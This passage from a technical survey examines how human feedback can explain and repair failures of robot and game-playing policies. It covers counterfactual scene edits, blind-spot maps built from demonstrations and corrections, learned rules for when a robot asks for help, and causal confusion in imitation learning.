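The main study had 20 participants, each with 12 tasks. In the simplest environment an agent moved to a coloured goal, in the second it used a key to open a door on the way, and the third was VIMA. The cause of each failure was a changed object, a new distractor, or something outside the concept list, such as a goal in a different corner. Participants had to name the object and the concept responsible, or answer that the cause wasn't on the list. They were significantly more accurate with counterfactual demonstrations than with the failed run alone (p < .001 in all three environments), and the improvement was largest in VIMA, which had the most concepts.

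People can use a counterfactual once the system has found the right one, but the study is weaker evidence that the system would find it for a real user. The researchers had created each failure, and an oracle demonstrator stood in for the user and performed every task as desired. A real user might hesitate or take a detour, and the search could then return the wrong edit or none at all.

The system had no valid counterfactual to show for tasks with causes outside the list, and the lack of one could have revealed the answer. That may explain part of the improvement.

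It is also unclear whether the same people saw both conditions. Peng and colleagues call the experiment "between-subject", which means that different people saw each condition, but they describe participants judging the failed run, then seeing a counterfactual and answering again. They report 240 responses, which fits one answer per person and task. Answering twice would give 480, unless they counted each pair of answers as one response. If the same people did answer twice, some of the improvement could come from having a second look. The statistical test also treats all responses as independent, although each person gave at least 12, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

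Peng and colleagues also tested whether people would reject an edit that conflicted with the user's goal. For example, the goal might be to go to the blue object, while the counterfactual showed the policy succeeding with a red one. Participants rejected such edits 79% of the time, and their answers differed significantly from those for goals where the colour didn't matter (p < .001). However, they were applying a goal that the researchers had written down, which is easier than noticing a preference of one's own.

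The other 21% could damage the policy. If a user wrongly accepts an edit, the system trains the policy to ignore something it should attend to, and every copy reinforces the mistake. The system might catch some of these errors by asking a second question before training. It could show the robot bringing the red object and ask whether that would be acceptable.

### Did the feedback repair the policy?

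To test the repair, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned policies with four kinds of copies. For one kind they varied concepts at random, and for another they always varied the right concept. For the other two, they varied the right concept as often as people had identified it after seeing either only the failed run or counterfactuals. They tested each policy on ten new tasks, and policies trained with more accurate feedback performed better.

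But the policies didn't train on what individual participants had answered. For the two human conditions, the researchers took the share of correct answers in each environment, $q$, and had the system vary the right concept at that rate and a random one otherwise. The expected success rate is then roughly

$$q\,G_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{random}},$$

where $G_{\text{right}}$ and $G_{\text{random}}$ are the success rates after varying the right concept and after varying random ones. Counterfactuals had already raised $q$. The policies in that condition were therefore bound to do better on average, provided that varying the right concept is more useful than varying random ones.

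This comparison shows that varying the right concept helps. It doesn't test the complete loop, in which a user gives a demonstration and answers a question, and the policy improves as a result. Real users' mistakes could also be more harmful than random ones, because a user who wrongly blames the coffee table will probably blame it again.

### Counterfactual states for game agents

Peng and colleagues consider *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) the closest earlier work to DFA. Its method trains a neural network to change an Atari game image as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, removing one enemy might make the agent move right instead of left. Unlike DFA, which explains a whole run, this method explains one action at a time. It also uses the agent's internal representation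 of the game, so it requires more than black-box access.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a later study in which 60 people tried to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. One agent couldn't see its own ship, but the two scored about equally well. Half the participants saw generated images with a minimal change, and the other half saw the most similar real game image in which the agent had acted differently.

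| Explanation | Found the flawed agent from video alone | Found it with explanations | Also named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image, minimal change | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Most similar real image | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the flaw correctly from the video alone, and guessing would give the right agent and flaw 12.5% of the time. The fall from 63% to 47% could be chance, but the real images didn't help much. They often differed from the original in many ways, with extra enemies or a restarted game, and participants found them confusing. The generated images were sometimes blurry or lacked a small object such as a shot, but little else changed. This supports DFA's preference for the smallest edit, and suggests that people can learn from an imperfect editor.

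### When an edit points to the wrong cause

A successful edit shows that one change was enough to alter the policy's behaviour in one scene, but other changes might have been enough too. Suppose the robot crashes because it can't make out a glass mug on a glass table. Either a ceramic mug or a wooden table would solve the problem. If the system tries the ceramic mug first and stops there, the user may never learn that the table contributed. The system should show all the smallest edits that work, and it can also check how far the result extends. *STACHE* (2025) does this for single decisions of a black-box policy. It finds the smallest change to the state that would alter the policy's action, and maps the surrounding states in which the action would stay the same.

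An edit may also change several properties at once. Replacing glass with ceramic makes the mug opaque, and may change its colour and reflections. To separate such effects, *VLA-Trace* (2026) hides the target object, the gripper or the background from robot policies in several ways. For example, filling an object in with the background colour removes its colour and texture but can leave a rough outline. If the policy still succeeds, it probably relies on the outline. For the mug, the system could try frosted glass. If the robot fetches the frosted mug as well as the ceramic one, transparency is a more likely cause of the failure than the glass itself.

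Chance can also mislead the search. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), simulated robots did household tasks in pairs of runs that had the same starting state and random seed and differed only in camera angle. Changing the angle turned a success at stacking bowls into a failure and a failure at soaking a pan into a success, but it didn't lower the success rate across all runs. Someone who saw only the pan runs would have blamed the original angle for the failure.

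DFA's formal description assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same state, so this problem doesn't arise. Many newer policies sample their actions at random. If such a policy succeeded 5% of the time whatever the scene looked like, about 22 of the 432 single edits would appear to fix the failure. As with repaired agent runs, the remedy is to run both the original scene and the most promising edits several times. An edit that succeeds in nine of ten runs is convincing if the original scene succeeds in one of ten, but not if the original succeeds in eight.

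The system can also reject a correct explanation because it requires actions to match. The user might carry the mug around the left side of a chair, while the policy, given a ceramic mug, goes around the right. Their actions differ even though both deliver the mug. Even starting one step late can misalign most of the actions, so a mismatch is an unreliable sign of failure. Peng and colleagues note that the system could use other distance measures, including ones that compare whole trajectories. Some of these allow for differences in timing, but they would still treat a different route as a mismatch.

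The system could instead use a success judge to assess each edited run. The judge would accept either route, but it would make some errors. Wu and Gao's judge passed 10% of failures. If only one of the 432 edits worked, a judge with that error rate would also pass about 43 that didn't. The system could use the judge to narrow down the edits, rerun the remaining ones and show the user the best few.

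### Causes missing from the list

Peng and colleagues assume only that their concept list covers some of the possible causes. If the real cause isn't on the list, the search should ideally find nothing, so the user knows to look elsewhere. But as with a missing reward feature, the search can attribute the failure to a listed concept instead. If glare from a lamp makes the robot fail, a darker mug might reduce the glare, and the system would identify the mug's colour as the cause.

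It can be hard to guess what belongs on the list. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects, locations and distractors. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres, which a list of objects' shapes and colours would miss, cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

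Benchmarks can provide a better starting list of factors to vary. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) varies the colour, texture and size of both the object the robot moves and the object that receives it. It also varies the lighting, table, background, distractors, camera position, starting positions and wording of the instruction. Varying the wording is useful because a policy can fail on one phrasing and succeed on another, which editing the scene would never reveal.

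### Editing photographs of real rooms

Peng and colleagues tested DFA only in simulation, where the editor can change an object's colour directly. They acknowledged that a cluttered real room would be harder but expected progress in image editing to help, and later work shows that it has.

Majumdar and colleagues edited real photographs from the robot's cameras using instructions such as "add a person close to the table." They generated four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model chose the best one or rejected them all. They predicted the policy's success rate without running it, by measuring how far the edited images were from normal ones in the policy's internal representation. In more than 500 real trials under twelve conditions, the predictions were off by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for another. Collecting new training data in the three conditions with the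 lowest predicted success rates made the policy two to seven times as successful in them, and also helped in conditions where they had collected no data. A black-box user could edit the images but couldn't make the predictions, because those depend on the policy's internals.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a method that needs only the policy's actions in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They edited a photograph from the overhead camera and generated matching views for the other three cameras. A video model then took the policy's actions and generated what the cameras would show next. This let the policy complete a run in a scene that didn't physically exist, which is the kind of run DFA's search needs.

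For the strongest policy, the video model predicted that nearby soft toys would do the least harm, a coloured cloth in the background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The team recreated the scenes with real objects and found the same order. The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, a more familiar object. It chose the wrong object, so practice at grasping brushes might not have helped.

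These results are about a policy's average performance, while DFA is meant to explain one failure. But DFA could use them to choose where to start its search, for example with the target object before the background.

The video model's runs lasted only eight seconds. It had trouble with contact between the gripper and small objects, and sometimes an object appeared from nowhere, so if a generated mug slips, the policy may not be at fault. The model also predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved, so a generated failure should count for less than a generated success. People scored the videos, and watching all 432 single edits would take almost an hour.

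Someone without an image editor can change the room itself. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) used an algorithm to suggest where an added obstacle should make a wheeled robot move differently. The researchers tested a suggestion by putting a cardboard box there. Physical changes like this are practical for checking one or two promising edits, but not for searching through hundreds.

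DFA might also work better if it diagnosed several failures before fine-tuning, instead of fine-tuning after each one. *RoboMD* (2024) searches for variations in the environment that make a policy fail, and the user selects the ones to fix. Fine-tuning on all the selected failures together worked better than adapting to them in stages.

### Asking which features matter

In DFA, the search determines which concept to ask the user about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way to choose the question from the user's own demonstrations. A user who is careful to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop will move the cup past the laptop at a similar distance each time. If the distance varies widely, either it doesn't matter to the user or the user wasn't paying attention to it.

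In their model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta,\beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures feature $i$, such as the distance to the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the user cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the demonstration is equally probable for every value of $\theta_i$, so it contains no evidence about whether the user cares. The robot therefore says that it is uncertain about how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests demonstrations that take it into account.

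A study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested this. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or were told which feature it was uncertain about. All of them knew the task's four goals. Those who watched the robot still often misidentified the feature that needed attention, which supports DFA's premise that seeing a failure isn't enough to identify its cause.

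Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions made it slightly worse. But this advantage depended on the system giving more weight to the feature it knew people were attending to. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The robot also always named the right feature, which a real system couldn't guarantee.

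Five participants preferred to hear the feature's name, five preferred to watch the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked watching said it gave them a concrete path to correct. DFA offers both kinds of help, since it shows the user a pair of runs and names the concept that differs between them.

Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the uncertain feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. In DFA, the user already answers this question, but only after giving a demonstration, because the search needs one for comparison. If a feature can be identified without that search, asking first could save the user a minute of work.

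Users can also state what matters in their own words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which turns a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" into changes to the robot's list of features. A language model adds the distance to the laptop, extends it to other electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that DFA can treat a concept as irrelevant only for one value or for all values, but some users might accept a blue or green mug and not a red one. Extending a feature to related cases, as FLEX does, could help here, since a language model could work out which values to group from what the user says.

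In a study, 12 participants rated FLEX significantly higher than a method that can only add features, both for how well it performed the task and for how well it understood their intent. However, the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and all were common-sense, such as keeping a candle away from tissues. They acknowledge that FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive.

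Other methods use language to decide which features to ignore. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a language model votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant to the task. The size of the majority determines how strongly the system assumes a feature is irrelevant. *Masked IRL* (2025) infers irrelevant features from the user's instruction and penalises the learned reward for responding to them. The penalty has a similar purpose to DFA's edited copies but doesn't require an image editor.

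These methods could greatly shorten DFA's search, but a language model's predictions of what matters are based on people in general. Merker and colleagues prompt the model for what a typical human would consider necessary. Most people would probably say that a mug's material is irrelevant when they want it fetched, so such a filter could remove material from the list. The user who thinks of the glass object as a cup would then never get the question that would reveal the misunderstanding. It would be safer to use the model's votes to order the list, with unlikely concepts last, than to remove any.

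## Can feedback map the situations in which the policy goes wrong?

DFA explains a failure after it has happened, but a user also wants to know where the policy will fail next. Ankile and colleagues found that failures often cluster in certain regions of the possible starting states. If human feedback can locate those regions, the policy can signal for help when it enters one.

### States that look alike

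*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies errors that an agent can't foresee because it doesn't perceive what makes the situation different. In its example, an agent learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The agent has no feature for ambulances, so it can't tell an ambulance from any other large white vehicle. It keeps driving when it should pull over, and more practice in the same simulator wouldn't change that.

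They call such a state a blind spot. Let $s_{\text{real}}$ be the real situation and $o(s_{\text{real}})$ the state that the agent perceives. The function $A(s_{\text{real}}, a)$ is 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in that situation and 0 if it is acceptable. A perceived state $s$ is a blind spot, written $B(s)=1$, if

$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}}:\ o(s_{\text{real}})=s \ \text{ and }\ A(s_{\text{real}},\pi(s))=1.$$

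One real situation in which the policy's action is unacceptable is enough, however rare it is.

Removing the ambulance from the scene wouldn't change what this agent does, so DFA's action-matching test couldn't identify the ambulance as the cause. If retraining on a demonstration taught the agent to pull over for the ambulance, it would also pull over for every white van, because it can't tell them apart.

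Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to predict its blind spots. They assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size and colour. The agent can then ask for help near large white vehicles, although many of these requests will be unnecessary because the vehicle is an ordinary van.

### Two ways a label can mislead

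The person labels real situations, but the agent can only store each label under the state it perceives. This causes errors called state-representation noise. Suppose 5% of the situations the agent perceives as "large white vehicle ahead" include an ambulance. The chance that 20 labels are all "acceptable" is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. It takes 59 "acceptable" labels to bring that chance below 5%. No number of them proves the state safe, but a single "unacceptable" label proves that it is a blind spot, provided the person made no mistake.

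Demonstrations add a different error. The system treats a difference between what the person did and what the policy would have done as a sign of trouble but, as with DFA's action matching, the difference may be harmless. For example, a driver may change lanes behind a slow lorry when the agent would have stayed in lane. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this action-mismatch noise. Corrections avoid it because the person watches the agent and intervenes only when its action is unacceptable. If the person doesn't intervene, the system labels the action "acceptable".

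### From labels to a request for help

After collecting feedback, the system has a list of labels for each state the agent perceived. Many lists are mixed, with perhaps six "acceptable" labels and four "unacceptable" ones. To estimate how reliable the labels are, the system uses the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for working out observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers.

The algorithm estimates three quantities: the share $\alpha$ of states that are blind spots, the probability $b$ that a label for a blind spot is "unacceptable", and the probability $q$ that a label for a safe state is "unacceptable". It starts by using each state's share of "unacceptable" labels as its probability of being a blind spot. From these probabilities it calculates $\alpha$, $b$ and $q$, and then uses them to update the probability for every state. For a state with $k$ "unacceptable" labels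 out of $n$, the new probability is

$$p = \frac{\alpha\, b^k(1-b)^{n-k}}{\alpha\, b^k(1-b)^{n-k} + (1-\alpha)\,q^k(1-q)^{n-k}}.$$

The algorithm repeats the two calculations until the values converge. If they converge to $\alpha=0.1$, $b=0.4$ and $q=0.1$, a state with four "unacceptable" labels out of ten has a 71% probability of being a blind spot, although it would be classified as safe by majority vote. With one such label out of ten, the probability is about 1%.

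For corrections, the researchers set $q$ to zero because their overseer never objects to an acceptable action. One objection therefore makes it certain that the state is a blind spot. For the white-vehicle state, where $b$ is 0.05, twenty clean labels lower the probability of a blind spot only from 10% to about 4%.

To extend these estimates to states that nobody has labelled, the system trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could be right nearly all the time by calling every state safe. To prevent this, the system repeats the blind-spot examples in the training data until they are as common as safe ones.

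Rebalancing makes the classifier predict blind spots too often, so the system holds back 30% of the data and uses it to choose a threshold at which the share of states marked as blind spots roughly matches the share in the original data. When the predicted probability of a blind spot exceeds this threshold during a run, the agent asks the overseer what to do, takes that action and then continues by itself.

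This procedure suits agents whose states consist of a few numbers. A robot that works from camera images almost never receives the same image twice, so labels wouldn't accumulate for any one state. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) suggests grouping similar states first. With a black-box policy, the system would also have to guess which scenes the policy treats as similar.

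### Why demonstrations miss the dangerous states

The 2018 experiments used two simple games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle under falling fruit. It learned with good fruit only, but in the test some fruit on the right-hand side is bad. The agent can't tell bad fruit from good, and it loses 100 points if it is directly under a bad one. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes. It learned to fly high, but it loses 100 points for doing so near copper pipes, which it can't tell from steel ones.

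A program acted as the overseer in both games. The researchers trained it with all the relevant features, so it could calculate how much worse any action was than the best one. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in FlappyBird.

The table shows how well the classifier found blind spots in Catcher, measured by F1 score.

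| Feedback | Strict, labelled states | Strict, unseen states | Lenient, labelled states | Lenient, unseen states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, differences reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
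| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Corrections from a strict overseer were no better than demonstrations. A strict overseer intervenes at every small deviation, which keeps the agent on the route a demonstration would have taken. A lenient overseer lets the agent act on its own until it is about to make a serious mistake, so the labels come from the states where the agent errs.

A good demonstrator moves away from bad fruit immediately, so the recording contains only states at a safe distance from it. The agent moves towards all fruit and soon reaches states that no demonstration covered. The same happens in FlappyBird, where the demonstrator flies low from the start but the agent climbs.

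Scores under the lenient overseer fell when the overseer reviewed each difference between the demonstration and the agent's intended action, although this should have helped by removing the action-mismatch noise. While the agent was far from the fruit, moving towards it was still acceptable, so the review changed most of the warnings to "acceptable" labels. The agent then approached the fruit without asking for help and had no data about what to do when it got close.

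Feedback on randomly chosen states gave by far the best map. Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider this approach unrealistic, since people don't normally judge an agent at random moments. A scene editor like the one DFA requires could make it more practical, if users can judge a single action in a scene they haven't watched develop.

In FlappyBird, the researchers measured how much reward the agent earned when it asked for help at predicted blind spots:

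| Rule for asking | Strict: reward | Strict: steps with a request | Lenient: reward | Lenient: steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, differences reviewed | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

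With the lenient overseer, the rule learned from corrections earned the highest reward of any learned rule. It closed 58% of the reward gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only 14% of steps. But its reward was −125, which shows that the agent was still flying into danger.

Corrections also have a gap, which the 2020 paper examines. The overseer steers the agent away before it reaches the worst states, so those states never get a label. When a game of Catcher began close to a bad fruit, the agent didn't ask for help. With a lenient overseer, it earned less reward than an agent trained on demonstrations, even though its map was more accurate. The demonstration-trained agent asked for help whenever it would have acted differently from the demonstrator, and this excessive caution kept it away from the fruit.

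Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first used the recordings to learn how the game usually develops, predicted where the agent would have gone after each rejected action, and marked the next few states as unacceptable too. In Catcher, this worked about as well as collecting labels while the agent ran into danger without being stopped. The second added some corrections to an existing set of demonstrations, which improved both the map and the reward.

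They also found that a less consistent demonstrator can be more informative. When the demonstrator picked at random among acceptable actions, the Dawid-Skene step classified 93% of states correctly, compared with 48% when the demonstrator always took the best action. With only the best actions for comparison, the safe states fell into two groups, one where the agent always agreed with the demonstrator and another where it often differed harmlessly. The algorithm confused this split with the one between safe states and blind spots. Varied demonstrations produced some differences in every safe state and many more in the blind spots, so the two were easier to separate.

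The agent's reward nevertheless fell from 45 to −10. The algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were and so set the threshold too high, which cut requests from 29% of steps to 15%. As with success judges, a model can rank cases well and still lead to bad decisions. Another approach used a third of the label budget for best-action demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots are, and the rest for varied demonstrations. This gave a much better reward than varied demonstrations alone.

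### From a region to a missing concept

If a map of blind spots associates errors with large white vehicles, a user could wrongly conclude that size or colour is the cause.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, look for the concept itself. They assume that the agent's sensors can detect ambulances but that the agent learned to ignore them, since the simulator had none. The method treats the policy as a black box and works as follows:

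1. It trains a simple model to predict the human's actions from all the available features, and keeps the features that the model uses.
2. It removes those that add nothing to the features the agent already relies on.
3. When the agent would act differently from the human and one of the remaining features is present, it labels the state as a blind spot of the agent.
4. When they differ and none of those features is present, it attributes the difference to a human error.

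The last step matters because the human in this study has blind spots too. In the driving test, the human handles ambulances well but not trucks, while the agent handles trucks well but not ambulances. The system trains a model of each one's blind spots and gives control to whichever is less likely to err. In both test environments, the system earned nearly as much reward as a controller that had learned from experience in that environment when to switch between the human and the agent.

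Feature selection was essential. Trees were green in the simulator and red in the test environment, a difference that is irrelevant to driving. When the system used every feature, it associated the red trees with the agent's blind spots and always gave the human control. The method also doesn't address situations that neither the agent nor the human can handle.

### Overseers who are people

The 2019 and 2020 experiments also used programs in place of people, and the 2020 paper lists tests with real users as future work. According to that paper, people's corrections will probably arrive late, so the system may link them to the wrong action.

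Later research suggests that the difference is larger than a delay. For *Q-OIL*, eight experienced teleoperators supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not they intervened, but the interventions came when progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps.

The researchers then tested how well three models predicted interventions they hadn't been fitted to. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the model predicted.

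| Model of the overseer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at random, as often as people do | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Intervenes when the action is poor | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Intervenes when progress stalls | 0.18 | 0.61 |

The overseer in the blind-spot experiments belongs in the middle row, so the results for corrections may not carry over to people. Even the best model got more than four out of five predictions wrong.

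An intervention doesn't prove that the robot's action was unacceptable, either. By a separately trained reference policy's estimate, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. This undermines the rule that one objection makes a blind spot certain. Suppose a person wrongly objects to 2% of acceptable actions. One objection among 20 labels for the white-vehicle state would then raise the probability of a blind spot from 10% to only about 13%.

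Other work tries to learn when people intervene. In a study from *MILE* (2025), people supervised a real robot and intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. MILE's model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on their earlier ones. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses such predictions to decide when an agent should ask for help. In driving and grid-world simulations, the agent needed fewer interventions than with competing methods, but the tests again involved no people.

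*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned alert rule with twenty participants. Each supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an area, while also checking the objects it had detected. A simple rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The learned rule also used an estimate, based on recorded simulated missions, of whether a person's help would make a difference.

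| Ten-minute session | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned rule let the robot explore more with fewer interruptions, though participants didn't trust the robot significantly more. This is good evidence that learning when to ask can help real users, but most participants were novices and the study covered only one kind of mission. The researchers compared the rule with stronger alternatives only in simulation, where simulated users answered every alert at once. The rule also learned to maximise explored area, so it wouldn't detect that a particular user wanted something else.

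### Asking when progress stops

If people intervene when progress stalls, a robot could use the same sign to ask for help. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, do this with Robometer-4B, the model that also served as a success judge in earlier comparisons. It estimates from the video and the instruction how far the task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system asks for help in either of two cases:

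- Over the last 75 estimates, progress has fallen almost steadily and is at least 0.05 below its peak, as when the robot drops an object.
- Over the last 225 estimates, progress shows no upward trend, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp.

The rule requires no access to the policy's internals and no new training when the policy changes. With the best settings for each of four simulated tasks, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 in telling failed runs from successful ones. One group of settings, chosen on four tasks, worked almost as well on two others.

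The researchers used the same settings on a real robot arm. A person took over when the system signaled for help, and the researchers then trained the policy on the corrections. The table lists success rates after two rounds for this method and two others. ThriftyDAgger signals for help when a situation seems new or risky, and Diff-DAgger does so when the policy's choice of action seems uncertain.

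| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so luck could explain many of the differences between methods. The policy's improvement on all four tasks with unchanged settings is more telling. The other two methods often interrupted runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds.

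Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system reacts only once a failure has begun, and that a stalled robot may continue for several seconds before it asks for help. That delay is acceptable for a missed grasp but not for a pan that is about to fall. A blind-spot map can prompt a request for help before the agent acts, but it first needs labels from the user.

A progress monitor could help collect those labels by choosing which moments to show the user. But it would miss cases like the ambulance, because a car that fails to pull over is still making good progress along its route. So the user would also need to judge some runs in which nothing seemed wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest choosing such runs by expected information gain, but haven't tested this.

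## Can success or failure alone show which inputs misled the policy?

A map of weak regions shows where a policy fails, but not which part of its input misled it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive by imitating a person. The camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only once the car brakes, so the policy doesn't start braking, even when a pedestrian is ahead. The same kind of policy drives well if someone covers the dashboard during training.

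This is causal confusion, in which the policy acts on something that merely accompanies the expert's actions as if it caused them. Someone who watched the crash would probably suspect the pedestrian's clothing or the weather before the dashboard.

### Why more information made the driver worse

In recordings of a human driver, the brake light predicts the driver's next action very well, because a person who is braking usually keeps braking for a while. Suppose a recording has 600 frames and the driver brakes five times. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only in the frame where each braking starts and the frame just after it ends, so it matches the driver in 590 frames, or 98%. It would score about the same on new recordings of the same driver, since the light follows the brake there too. The problem therefore doesn't show up in held-out accuracy and appears only when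 the policy drives and its own actions control the light.

To reproduce the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs for five tasks. Two were simple control problems: MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, and Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot. The other three were Atari games, with the previous action shown as a small number on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data, but those with the extra input either needed far more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out error and the score.

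In a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, a policy that could see the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that couldn't. But when it controlled the car, it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions as the other policy.

The problem persists in newer robots. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Adding past camera images lowered its success rate on two of four tasks, from 11% to 0% in the drawer search and from 40% to 25% in moving marshmallows. The robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

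In simulation, Mark and colleagues trained a policy to track how many buttons it had pressed, which its task required. Its count became more accurate on unseen expert runs but much less accurate on its own runs, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They blame the demonstrations, which cover too few of the histories a policy can produce once it starts making mistakes. On one real task, enough extra demonstrations closed the gap.

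Even with careful statistics, recordings of the expert can't always show which inputs caused its actions and which only correlated with them. In MountainCar, the two inputs the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its next action, while the irrelevant previous action shared 0.65. When de Haan and colleagues controlled for the preceding state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, and the irrelevant input had the highest. The figures fell because the preceding state and action largely determine the current state, which therefore adds almost no information about the next action. Finding the cause requires changing the inputs and seeing what happens.

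### Scoring the inputs by how runs turn out

Their method trains one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs. A mask $G$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each input, where zero hides the input. The policy receives the masked inputs and the mask itself:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask. Including $G$ lets the policy distinguish a hidden brake light from one that is off. The method then works as follows:

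1. It trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations, with a new random mask for each example.
2. It picks a mask, runs the policy for a whole episode and records only the total return, the sum of the rewards.
3. It fits a linear score to the results so far, $\hat R(G) = b + \sum_i w_i G_i$, in which $w_i$ estimates how much input $i$ adds to the return.
4. It picks the next mask at random, favouring inputs with high $w_i$, and repeats steps 2 and 3.
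5. At the end, it keeps the inputs with positive $w_i$ and hides the rest.

With two inputs, the car might earn these illustrative returns:

| Inputs the policy receives | Return |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian and light | 2 |
| Pedestrian only | 9 |
| Light only | 1 |
| Neither | 2 |

The average return is 5.5 when the pedestrian is visible and 1.5 when hidden, so the pedestrian's effect is +4. For the light, the average is 1.5 when visible and 5.5 when hidden, an effect of −4. The method therefore keeps the pedestrian and hides the light, without anyone having to say when the car went wrong or what it should have done.

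The linear score makes the search manageable. Thirty inputs have over a billion possible masks, but the score has only 31 numbers to estimate. However, it can miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. If a robot worked well with either of two cameras alone but badly with both or neither, each camera's average effect would be zero.

### Returns compared with expert actions

When an expert is available, the method can use their actions instead of returns. It runs the policy under random masks and finds the situations where the policy's actions vary most between masks. The expert says what they would do in those situations, and the method favours the masks under which the policy does the same.

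Returns and expert actions both identified the right inputs on MountainCar and Hopper. Using returns took tens of episodes and brought performance close to that of a policy that had never received the misleading input. Using expert actions closed only part of the gap, but took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that lets the imitator act, asks the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, and retrains on the answers. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards.

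Returns still helped on the Atari games. A separate network compressed each image into 30 or 50 values, and the method chose among them. In Pong and UpNDown, it performed as well as a policy that used the same compression but had no misleading number on the screen. When the researchers varied only the values that the method had rejected for a Pong image, the on-screen number changed but the ball and paddles stayed in place.

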